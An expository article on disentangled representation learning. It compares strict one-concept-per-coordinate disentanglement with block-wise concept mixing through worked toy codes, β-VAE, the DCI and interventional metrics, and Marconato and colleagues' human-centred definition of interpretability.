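# Mixing Concepts in Learned Representations: When It Stays Interpretable, and How It Compares with Strict Disentanglement

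## Representations, concepts and what it means to mix them

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and computes its answer from them. The list is called a representation, and each number is a coordinate. In a trained network, a coordinate is often a single neuron, which *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, defines as one coordinate of a layer. A photograph of a room might become a few hundred coordinates, and ordinary training gives us no reason to expect any one of them to match something people have a word for.

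Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to learn representations with a more readable layout. Most methods aim for strict disentanglement, in which each coordinate encodes at most one property of the scene. For example, one coordinate might encode an object's horizontal position and another its colour. A weaker view allows several properties to share a group of coordinates if the properties belong together and a person can understand how the group combines them. The two views differ even for a single object with a position and a colour.

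### Factors, concepts and interventions

A factor is a property of the world that helped produce the input. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, gives the example of an indoor video in which someone flips the light switch. A representation with one coordinate for "lights on or off" changes only in that coordinate, while a representation made of raw pixels changes in every pixel.

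A concept is a property that a particular person can recognise and name, and it need not coincide with any factor. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of an apple that looks ripe. The biological processes that make it look ripe are factors, but most people know nothing about them. Most people immediately understand "redness", even though it does not cause the apple's appearance. Concepts also vary from person to person. A colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped produce the image, and a patient may not understand an explanation in which a doctor uses the word "intraepithelial".

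The gap matters because a representation can separate the factors perfectly and still be hard to interpret. Whitney imagines a model of share prices in which the most accurate single coordinate blends public opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about the central bank's next move. Three separate coordinates, one for each of these, would describe the market less accurately but be easier for a person to understand. In the example below, the factors are also concepts, so this problem does not arise.

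An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Switching on a lamp by hand while its timer is off is an intervention on the lamp. Interventions are useful here because factors often occur together. Suppose the red objects in a collection of pictures are mostly on the left. A coordinate that tracks only hue will then also predict position fairly well, and looking at more of the same pictures will not show whether it tracks position too. We can find out by moving one object while keeping its colour fixed and checking whether the coordinate changes.

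### One object, four codes

A picture shows one object on an empty background, at horizontal position x = 3 and vertical position y = 4, with a hue of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) builds its definition around nearly the same example, a grid on which a single object moves in four directions and changes colour. Here are four small representations, or codes, of the object, and how each changes when the hue rises by 0.1 or when the object moves one step to the right.

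| Code | Coordinates | Object as given | Hue up by 0.1 | One step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | x, y, hue | (3, 4, 0.2) | (3, 4, 0.3) | (4, 4, 0.2) |
| Rotated | (x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2, hue | (4.95, 0.71, 0.2) | (4.95, 0.71, 0.3) | (5.66, 0, 0.2) |
| Polar | distance from the origin, angle, hue | (5, 53.1°, 0.2) | (5, 53.1°, 0.3) | (5.66, 45°, 0.2) |
| Hue-mixed | x + 10 hue, x − 10 hue, y | (5, 1, 4) | (6, 0, 4) | (6, 2, 4) |

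The rotated code measures position along axes tilted by 45 degrees. The polar code gives the object's distance and direction from the corner where x and y are both zero. In these two codes, as in the plain one, a change of hue changes only the last coordinate. In the hue-mixed code, it changes two coordinates. One of them goes from 5 to 6, as it also does when the object moves one step to the right, so a person watching that coordinate alone cannot tell a change of hue from a change of position.

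The hue-mixed code still contains all the original information. Half the sum of its first two coordinates is x, (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and their difference divided by 20 is the hue, (5 − 1)/20 = 0.2. The other codes are as easy to undo. For the rotated code, x is (4.95 − 0.71)/√2 and y is (4.95 + 0.71)/√2. For the polar code, x is 5 cos 53.1° and y is 5 sin 53.1°. A transformation that can be undone without loss is called an invertible map. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is invertible, whereas rounding a temperature to the nearest ten degrees loses the exact value.

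Mutual information makes "lost nothing" precise. It measures how much one learns about one variable by seeing another. For variables A and B, it is the average of log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], where p(a, b) is the probability of seeing the two values together and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, it is zero for two unrelated coin flips and one bit for a fair coin flip and an accurate report of it. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, prove that continuous one-to-one maps leave mutual information unchanged, and recall the standard result that no map applied to a variable can increase it. All four codes are such maps, provided that in the polar case the object stays away from the origin, where the angle is undefined, and from the line where the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. So all four hold the same information about the object,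 and about anything else one might want to predict from it.

The codes distribute information differently across their coordinates. Suppose x is 3 or 4 and hue is 0.2 or 0.3, each chosen by an independent fair coin flip. In the plain code, the hue coordinate carries one bit about hue and nothing about x. In the hue-mixed code, the first coordinate can be 5, 6 or 7. A 5 or 7 determines the hue, but a 6, which occurs half the time, leaves both hues equally likely, so this coordinate carries half a bit about hue. It also carries half a bit about x, for the same reason, and the second coordinate likewise carries half a bit about each. Recovering the full bit about either x or hue therefore requires both coordinates.

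Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, show that representations containing the same information can differ in how easy they are to read. They gave a simple linear classifier the raw pixels from the top halves of images of handwritten digits, and it named the digit correctly about 85% of the time. They then put invertible networks between the pixels and the classifier. Such networks keep all the information whatever their settings, but some settings raised the accuracy and others, which the researchers trained for the purpose, pushed it below that of the raw pixels. As a thought experiment, they also consider PNG compression. The compressed file contains the whole image, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits. A linear classifier is only a stand-in for a human reader, and people may find different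 things easy to read.

A learning method also can't always determine from the pictures alone which code is the right one. If x and y are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, so are the two rotated coordinates, and a world built on tilted axes would produce the same pictures in the same proportions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves a general theorem that for any data from independent factors, one can construct a second set of factors, thoroughly entangled with the first, that yields the same observations. A method that uses only observations must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem leaves out any structure real data may have, which may favour one solution in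 practice. Without such structure, the choice has to come from labels or from assumptions built into the method.

### Three things that go by the name of mixing

People use "mixing" and "entanglement" for at least three different situations, and much of the confusion in this area comes from running them together.

One kind of mixing spreads a single concept over several coordinates. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, give the example of an object's orientation, an angle θ between 0 and 360 degrees. Written as single numbers, 1 and 359 degrees are far apart, although the orientations differ by only 2 degrees. Written as pairs (sin θ, cos θ), they become (0.017, 1.000) and (−0.017, 1.000), which are close. Although neither coordinate is the angle itself, both carry information only about the angle. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore count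 this code as disentangled, and argue that a good definition should not require one coordinate per factor. Colour is also spread over several coordinates when it is written as amounts of red, green and blue.

Several related concepts can also combine in one group of coordinates. Such a group, treated as a unit, is called a block, and so is the group of concepts that belongs to it. In the rotated and polar codes, x and y form a block called position, and the first two coordinates form the matching block of the code. Each of these coordinates depends on both x and y, which is called within-block mixing. Sometimes this mixing seems unavoidable. Higgins and colleagues point out that turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same two turns in the opposite order. On their definition, rotations in three dimensions therefore cannot split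 into three independent parts and have to share a single block.

In cross-block mixing, a coordinate carries information from more than one block, as the hue-mixed code does with position and colour. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "nose shape" and "sky color", two concepts that a person would struggle to follow if they shared a group of coordinates.

Large networks also combine unrelated concepts more drastically, through what researchers call superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction in coordinate space and letting the directions overlap. *Math for AI safety* illustrates this with five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so when only one concept is present, at strength 1, measuring along a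 neighbouring direction gives 0.31. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats the general case, in which concepts at right angles can be read independently and others interfere in proportion to their overlap. Unlike the hue-mixed code, the pentagon code is not invertible, because two numbers cannot determine five arbitrary strengths. It works only because few of the concepts are present at once.

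### Must each coordinate carry one concept?

The hue-mixed code is unacceptable under both views, but the views differ on the rotated and polar codes. They differ on whether each coordinate must represent one concept, or whether it is enough for each block of coordinates to represent one family of concepts.

The strict answer lets a person read one coordinate while ignoring the rest, and nobody has to decide beforehand which concepts belong together. *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) notes that β-VAE and its relatives, a well-known family of networks that learn to compress and rebuild images, assume that each factor sits in a single coordinate. Higgins and colleagues found the same assumption in most of the disentanglement scores of their day. The main objection is that the axes are a convention. Tilting the grid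 by 45 degrees turns the plain code into the rotated one without touching the object. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues accept any rotation of the position axes once position counts as one unit.

The block view is vulnerable at that last condition because someone has to choose the blocks. If x, y and hue are put into one block, the hue-mixed code passes as well. Measuring the information in each coordinate does not distinguish this code from the rotated one. If y is also settled by a coin flip between two neighbouring values, the first rotated coordinate carries half a bit about x and half a bit about y, the same split that the hue-mixed code has between x and hue. Distinguishing the codes therefore depends on judging that x and y belong together and x and hue do not. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a division leaving position and colour mixed is possible but "not natural",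 and they leave finding natural divisions to later work.

Some researchers try to derive the blocks from statistics. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) requires groups of coordinates to be independent of one another but allows dependence within a group. *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* describes a method that learns which coordinates form a block, given only an upper limit on the number of blocks. But statistical independence does not determine meaning, since an object's x and y coordinates can be independent and still make up one position in a person's mind. Marconato and colleagues instead include the person in their definition, which they call block-wise alignment.

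The terminology is also unsettled. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) calls a coordinate, or a group of coordinates, interpretable with respect to a concept if it contains information about that concept only. To apply this definition, one must first decide whether "position", for example, is one concept or two. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) finds no general agreement on what "disentanglement" means.

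Researchers who study language models have a version of this dispute. In some of the models' internal spaces, no operation singles out individual neurons, so researchers look for concepts along arbitrary directions, and a "coordinate" is the value along a chosen direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that single directions best describe all concepts, from a weaker one, that they best describe some. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports "genuine disagreement" over whether the right unit is a neuron, a direction or something larger.

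The choice matters to anyone who wants to explain a network's output, correct its mistakes or steer it. Marconato and colleagues describe a classifier that labels a picture of a red sports car "positive". A map of the pixels that mattered does not show whether the label depends on "car", "red" or "sporty". An explanation in concepts could, if each concept means what its name suggests. Correcting mistakes also depends on concepts meaning what their names suggest. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then bases its answer on them alone. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) explains that an expert, such as a doctor, can overrule a concept the model got wrong. For steering, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers found a component for the concept "Golden Gate Bridge" inside a network. When they strengthened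 it, the network's output kept returning to the bridge.

The four codes show what can go wrong with such an edit. Suppose someone wants a hue of 0.3 and raises the first coordinate of the hue-mixed code from 5 to 6, leaving the others alone. The new code, (6, 1, 4), decodes to a hue of 0.25 and an x of 3.5, so the colour changes by only half the intended amount and the object also moves. Raising the first coordinate of the rotated code by 1 moves the object 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards without changing its colour. This is a problem only for someone who wanted to move the object straight to the right by changing a single number.

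## Sprite images and the case for one concept per coordinate

Much of the early research on strict disentanglement used dSprites, a set of small synthetic images that Matthey and colleagues released in 2017. Each image shows one simple shape, fully determined by five factors: the kind of shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) points out that the images contain no noise and cover every combination of the factors exactly once. Researchers therefore know the true value of every factor, and no factor predicts any other. Most people can also name all five, so each factor matches a concept, and strict disentanglement should work on these images if it works anywhere.

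### The hope behind disentanglement

*Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, set out the hope for disentangling that later papers cite. The factors behind a scene interact in complicated ways, as objects and their shadows do, but they tend to change independently, and only a few change from one moment to the next. The review contrasts disentangling with building features that ignore information irrelevant to the task. When future tasks are unknown, we can't tell what to ignore, so it is safest to separate as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical.

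This advice does not yet require one coordinate per factor. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) calls a representation disentangled if a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can recover the factors from it, ideally using only a few coordinates. Of the four codes in the previous section, only the polar code would fail, because it needs a more complicated transformation. In the rotated and hue-mixed codes, x is a weighted sum of two coordinates.

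Suter and colleagues give a practical reason for requiring one concept per coordinate. A robot needs an object's shape and position to grasp it, but not its colour. To point at all the red objects, the robot needs position and colour. If each coordinate captures one factor, the robot can build a small model for each task from only the coordinates it needs, and changes in irrelevant factors will not affect those models. This is a good argument against mixing position with colour, but a weaker one against mixing x with y, because both tasks use the whole position.

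Rudin and colleagues treat disentanglement as part of interpretability. Their *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists disentangling neural networks, with and without labels, among ten open challenges. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), they define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make its reasoning understandable. On this view, researchers should build disentanglement into a network rather than hope to find it afterwards. One concept per coordinate is an easy constraint to state and check. But since the constraints depend on the domain, the definition also allows larger units in domains where people think in them.

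### The β-VAE objective

A 2017 paper led by Irina Higgins introduced β-VAE, which aims to learn disentangled representations from images without labels. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn together. An encoder turns an image into a code, and a decoder tries to redraw the image from the code. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the images:

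E[log p(image | code)] − β · KL(q(code | image) ‖ p(code))

The term on the left rewards accurate reconstruction. The decoder assigns the original image a probability, p(image | code), and E averages the log of that probability over the encoder's random draws of the code. The term is large when the code holds enough detail to reconstruct the image.

The term on the right penalizes that detail. The encoder's distribution for one image is q(code | image). The prior, p(code), is fixed, and in it every coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For one coordinate with mean μ and spread σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has no penalty and carries no information. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 2.31. β multiplies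 this penalty, and setting β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE. With β = 6, the penalty for the same coordinate is 13.8, so using it helps overall only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

Neither term refers to factors or concepts. The stronger penalty pushes the code towards a prior with independent coordinates, and giving each independent factor its own coordinate can achieve this. But a prior made of identical bell curves looks the same after any rotation, so the prior alone does not favour the plain code over the rotated one. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) cites a result by Rolinek and colleagues that explains the choice of axes. Because the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, VAEs tend towards axes like those of principal component analysis, which picks perpendicular directions according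 to how much the data vary along them. These axes may or may not match changes that people have words for.

### A score for one factor per coordinate

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a score now called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It requires data with known factors. Researchers compute a code for each image and train one predictor per factor to recover that factor from the code. They also need to measure how much each predictor relies on each coordinate. For a linear predictor, they use the size of its weights. For a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, they use how often the trees split on each coordinate.

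Let R_ij be the importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j. Dividing by the total for coordinate i gives the shares P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik, which add up to 1. With K factors, the disentanglement score of coordinate i is

D_i = 1 + (Σ_j P_ij log P_ij) / log K

The score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all factors. The overall disentanglement score averages the D_i, giving more weight to coordinates with more total importance, so an unused coordinate hardly counts. Completeness is the same calculation with coordinates and factors swapped, and measures whether each factor depends on a single coordinate. Informativeness is the prediction error.

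We can apply DCI to the four codes, with x, y and hue as the three factors, to see what the strict view counts as a fault. Suppose that x, y and ten times the hue vary independently over the same range, and that the importances for each factor add up to 1. The first rotated coordinate, (x + y)/√2, matters equally for x and y and not at all for hue, so its shares are ½, ½ and 0, and its score is 1 − log 2 / log 3 = 0.37. The first hue-mixed coordinate, x + 10 hue, has shares of ½, 0 and ½, so its score is also 0.37. In the polar code, distance and angle each matter equally for x and y, by symmetry.

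| Code | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Polar | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Hue-mixed | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.58 |

Like mutual information, DCI therefore distinguishes a readable mixture from an unreadable one only once we decide to treat position as a single factor. Adding the importances for x and y leaves two factors, position and hue. The two rotated coordinates then score 1, and the first two hue-mixed coordinates score 0.

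Eastwood and Williams recognised part of this problem. They write that the disentanglement and completeness scores are not valid when the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, because no method can then recover the factors beyond a rotation. They also note that a circular factor doesn't fit on one coordinate with a bell-shaped prior. Their test used 200,000 computer-generated images of a teapot, with two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue as factors. Several coordinates of the trained models resembled sine or cosine functions of the horizontal viewing angle.

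The choice of colour factors in that test also affects the score. A code that gave the teapot's hue, saturation and brightness would lose points for mixing red, green and blue, although many people would probably find it easier to read.

The result also depends on the predictor. In the teapot test, β-VAE with β = 6 scored 0.66 for disentanglement using linear predictors and 0.90 using random forests. The ordinary VAE scored 0.67 and 0.86, so the stronger penalty made little difference with either predictor.

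### A score based on interventions

DCI determines what a coordinate represents from how well it predicts the factors. Suter and colleagues instead measure how much the code changes under an intervention, so correlations between factors do not distort their measurement.

Their measure takes a group of coordinates, the factors that the group should represent, and other factors that should not affect it. They set the wanted factors to fixed values and compute the average code, then set the unwanted factors as well and compute the average again. The distance between the two averages is the post-interventional disagreement (PIDA). Taking the largest PIDA over the values of the unwanted factors, and then averaging over the values of the wanted ones, gives the expected maximal disagreement (EMPIDA). The robustness score is 1 minus the ratio of EMPIDA to its value when no factor is held fixed and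 all of them may change. A score of 1 means that the unwanted factors have no effect.

Suppose that x is 3 or 4, y is 4 or 5, and hue is 0.2 or 0.3, in every combination. A robustness score measures how well the first two coordinates of the hue-mixed code represent position without interference from hue. With x fixed at 3, their average over both hues is (5.5, 0.5). Forcing the hue to 0.2 moves the average to (5, 1), a distance of 0.71, and the other cases give the same distance. With nothing fixed, the average is (6, 1) and the farthest code is 1 away, so the score is 1 − 0.71/1 = 0.29. The first two coordinates of the rotated code do not depend on hue, so they score 1.

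If we score single coordinates instead, the codes tie again, since the first coordinate of either code has a robustness of 0.5 as a measure of x. The interventional measure can therefore distinguish the two codes only after someone has chosen position as the unit. If they chose x and hue instead, the first two hue-mixed coordinates would score 1.

Suter and colleagues compared their robustness score with others on representations from five kinds of VAE, each with ten coordinates. β-TCVAE came first on robustness, at 0.72, and last on the disentanglement part of DCI, at 0.16, partly because it left most of its coordinates unused. In another model, one coordinate followed size almost linearly and ranked in the top 18% by its DCI score, but in the bottom 4% for robustness. Changing position or rotation could move it considerably while size stayed the same, so someone who trusted the DCI score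 would have wrongly read it as size alone. The effects of position and rotation were each too noisy for the prediction-based scores to detect, and some appeared only when several factors changed together.

### More than 12,000 models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, examined whether methods like β-VAE can find the factors at all. Its theorem, introduced in the previous section, applies to more than bell curves and their rotations.

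Suppose x and y are independent and each uniform between 0 and 1. One can replace each value with the point of the same rank on a bell curve, rotate the resulting pair by 45 degrees, and convert back to ranks. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the bell curves, (0.91, −0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.18) after the conversion back. Raising x to 0.95 gives (0.88, 0.12), so both new numbers change although only x did. Yet across all images, the new numbers are also independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A decoder that first reverses these steps will draw the same images. Rotating by other angles gives infinitely many more such pairs.

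*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* notes that even infinite data would not help a method choose between the pairs, although it would be enough for a simple method that compares each new case with its nearest labelled examples.

To test whether the methods' built-in assumptions get around the theorem in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the VAE on seven image datasets, including dSprites and three versions of it with added colour, noise or backgrounds. They tried six strengths of each method's extra penalty and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. Every model used the same architecture and ten coordinates.

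On average across the sets of images, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A model with a good seed and a poor setting often beat one with a poor seed and a good setting.

Picking out the good models would make this less of a problem, but the disentanglement scores require known factors, and no label-free quantity the team tried, such as reconstruction error, consistently identified good models. Settings chosen on one set of images also transferred poorly to others. A model with the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials when the images and score stayed the same, 59.3% when only the images changed, and 54.9% when both changed.

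The penalty acts on the encoder's random draws, but researchers usually take the means μ as the representation. The experiment also found that as the penalty grew stronger, the coordinates of the draws generally became less correlated, while those of the means became more correlated. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that better-disentangled models let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They advise caution, since few of the models were well disentangled. They did not test whether people could interpret the models, so the experiment does not settle how much strict disentanglement helps interpretability. It does show that the unsupervised methods of 2018 could not reliably produce strict disentanglement, even on toy images.

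### Separating subspaces instead of axes

*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) describes a different definition, proposed by Higgins and colleagues in 2018, as a way to escape this result. The definition concerns how the world changes instead of how often each state occurs. It starts with a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. In Higgins and colleagues' grid world, an object that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one. All the moves and colour changes form a group G, which splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes, written G = G_x × G_y × G_c.

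Let f be the map from a state of the world, w, to its code. The definition requires every transformation g of the world to have a counterpart in the code, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w). Moving the object and then computing the code must give the same result as computing the code and then applying the counterpart of the move. The code must also split into parts, called subspaces, each of which responds to only one of the smaller groups.

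Higgins and colleagues give the example code (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)) for a grid with N cells in each direction and N colours c. Each entry is a point on a circle, so it needs two real coordinates, a cosine and a sine. When N = 8, a step to the right from x = 0 changes the first pair from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the other two pairs unchanged. The definition's example therefore uses six coordinates for three factors.

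This influential 2018 definition of disentanglement also permits different factors to share coordinates. Merging the horizontal and vertical moves into a single group of position moves, G_p, gives G = G_p × G_c. A code that mixes x and y in one subspace is disentangled under this two-way split, although it is entangled under the three-way split. The rotated and polar codes therefore pass under the two-way split, and the hue-mixed code fails. Higgins and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because different tasks need different levels of detail.

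The definition sets no limit on how complicated that mixing may be. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) repeats that a subspace may have any number of dimensions and any axes, and that changes within it may follow a nonlinear rule. In the polar code, a step to the right from (3, 4) adds 0.66 to the distance and subtracts 8.1 degrees from the angle, while the same step from (1, 1) adds 0.82 and subtracts 18.4 degrees. A person can work this out with a diagram, but the definition also allows a scrambled pair of coordinates that nobody could follow.

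*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) formally states a stronger version, which requires every transformation to act on its subspace as multiplication by a matrix. This excludes the polar code, but it also excludes the plain one, because no matrix adds 1 to every value of x. Linearity in this sense is therefore a poor guide to what people find readable. Neither version refers to a reader, which is one reason disentanglement does not suffice for interpretability.

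Higgins and colleagues also gave no method for learning such codes, although they suggested that an agent might discover useful splits by acting in the world and noticing what stays the same. In 2020, *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* reported that a general unsupervised method for splitting groups in which the order of transformations matters "remains elusive".

### When the factors are correlated

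The factors in dSprites are independent by design, which is rare outside synthetic data. Träuble and colleagues give foot length and body height as an example of correlated factors. People can imagine one changing without the other, but a network trained only on data from real people may encode both as a general "size".

Träuble and colleagues show why a VAE would entangle correlated factors. Suppose that in the training images, large objects mostly appear at large viewing angles. A disentangled VAE has one coordinate for size and one for angle, and its prior draws them independently. It would therefore generate many large objects at small angles, which the training images lack, leaving less probability for the images that do occur. A code with one coordinate for the common trend and another for departures from it fits better. Under some smoothness assumptions, they prove that a model with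 an independent prior can match the distribution of correlated data only if it is entangled. This is worse for strict disentanglement than the result for independent factors, where the disentangled solution fit at least as well as the alternatives.

Their experiments, which covered 4,260 models, show the predicted pattern. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in images of simple 3D scenes, typical models used one coordinate for the trend and another for departures from it. This code resembles the rotated code of the previous section, but it mixes two concepts that hardly anyone would group together. A pairwise entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate, averaged 0.38 for size and angle, compared with 0.09 for the typical uncorrelated pair. The score for size and angle was 0.13 when their correlation was weak and 0.08 when they were uncorrelated.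 On dSprites, a strong correlation between rotation and horizontal position had a smaller effect, raising the score from 0.11 to 0.17.

Disentanglement scores averaged over all the factors did not reveal the problem, which matters most when one of the correlated factors is a protected attribute such as sex. Someone who bases a decision on the other factor may then use the protected one without knowing it. In the experiments, a measure of this unfairness rose with the correlation.

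The mixing was orderly, however. One model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and the codes for these new combinations extended the grid formed by the familiar ones. This helps explain why a simple repair worked. Träuble and colleagues took 100 images with known size and angle and fitted a linear map from the two mixed coordinates to the two factors. The entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 labels it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. This repair can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour categories.

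Training on pairs of images that differ in just one factor, without labeling which one, often gave perfect DCI scores despite the correlation. Both remedies add information that the images alone do not contain, as the theorem for independent factors would suggest.

### Methods and metrics in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used these scores in other fields. *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025) compares models with nine scores, including the robustness score of Suter and colleagues. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports DCI for codes that describe the task a learning agent faces. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) tests methods on sequences with several factors. It also replaces the known labels with the judgements of a vision-language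 model, which changed the scores but left the ranking of the methods almost the same.

*GDLAM* (2026) combines the strict and group-based approaches. It describes a robot model whose code for an action consists of four groups of coordinates. Yet one of its scores, modularity, measures whether each coordinate carries information about at most one of seven factors, six for the movement of the robot's arm and one for its gripper. A group that mixed two directions of movement would score lower, whether or not an engineer could interpret it.

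In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics on codes they had built by hand, so they knew exactly how each code mixed the factors. They found that every common metric fails in some ordinary setting. As they added coordinates to a linearly mixed code, the disentanglement part of DCI rose from about 0.42 at 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 at ten, although the code was no less mixed. Another popular metric, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with its best-matching coordinate. With half as many coordinates as samples, it gave pure noise a score of 0.83. This error could easily occur with large language models, which have thousands of coordinates and are often tested on only a few hundred samples. Because the codes were artificial, the study does not show how often such failures occur with trained networks.

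Joshi and colleagues also question whether there is a single correct list of factors. In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, and resistance depends on temperature. A code could represent all four quantities or only temperature and current without losing information. They argue that the right level of description depends on the task and that nobody can determine it from the representation.

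The metrics examined each allow particular kinds of mixing. The mean correlation coefficient allows the coordinates to be reordered and rescaled, and one version also allows a nonlinear transformation of each coordinate. R², which measures how well a linear predictor recovers the factors, allows any invertible linear mixture. None of these metrics allows mixing within blocks while penalizing mixing across them. The rotated code loses points under DCI even though it leaves hue unmixed, and the hue-mixed code gets a perfect R².

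## A definition of interpretability that lets concepts mix within groups

Strict disentanglement compares a code with the factors behind the images, and a code can score perfectly even if nobody can understand it. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proposed a definition that also depends on the person reading the code. They call a representation interpretable if it lets a machine and a particular person communicate, and they call the property that makes this possible alignment, which here does not mean that an AI system shares human values. Their basic definition still requires one concept per coordinate. They then extend it to blocks, which are groups of coordinates that several concepts can share, provided that the person can follow how the group combines them.

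### Two observers and a set of knobs

The framework starts with factors, G, that produce an input, X, such as a picture. A machine turns the picture into a representation, M, and a person turns it into their own concepts, H, the properties they can recognise and name. G and H may differ, as with the ripe apple, and H may differ between people. In the preprint, the concepts in H are understandable by definition. A referee for *Entropy*, which published the paper, objected that each person understands them differently, so Marconato and colleagues specified that the concepts are understandable to the person who holds them.

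In a concept bottleneck model, the person reads these concepts directly from some of the coordinates of M. In most other networks, the coordinates have no names, and researchers extract concepts from them afterwards. The extracted concepts have to match H. They also have to describe what the network really does, a separate requirement called faithfulness. An explanation could use "red" exactly as the person does and still be wrong about whether the network relied on redness.

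A person and a machine can communicate if the names that the person gives to the concepts in H also fit the coordinates. Marconato and colleagues describe a game called name transfer that tests this. The person gets a display of the representation and one knob for each factor. Turning a knob intervenes on that factor. If the person turns the hue knob and sees only the third number change, they can call it "hue". In the simplest case, turning one knob does not move the others. This can hold even for correlated factors, such as colour and position in pictures where most red objects are on the left.

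Nobody has to build such knobs. When a network has learned without labels, researchers usually transfer names by collecting examples with known concepts and looking for coordinates that match them. In their replies to the referees, Marconato and colleagues call the game "purely hypothetical" and say they do not expect people to play it in full. They need the game to define success, and they designed alignment as a measurable property that guarantees success.

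Labels alone do not guarantee this. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example with two sets of concepts, one labelled in English and one in Latin. The sets can be translated consistently, but "unum" (one) means zero and "nulla" (none) means one, so someone who trusted the labels would misread every value. Training a small model, called a probe, to match the concepts between the sets reveals the swap, and relabelling corrects it.

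### One factor per coordinate, in a predictable order

Definition 6 of the 2023 paper covers the case in which each knob turns separately. Assume for now that the person understands some of the factors directly, and let I be the list of those factors and J the list of coordinates that the person is supposed to read. The representation is aligned if each of these coordinates has the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

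Here π(j) is the factor that coordinate j represents, μ_j is the rule that turns the factor into a number, and N_j is independent random noise. Two conditions apply:

- **D1.** Every factor in I has at least one coordinate. As long as a coordinate's own factor stays fixed, forcing the other factors to new values does not change the coordinate.
- **D2.** Averaged over the noise, the coordinate either always rises or always falls as its factor rises. In other words, it is monotonic in expectation.

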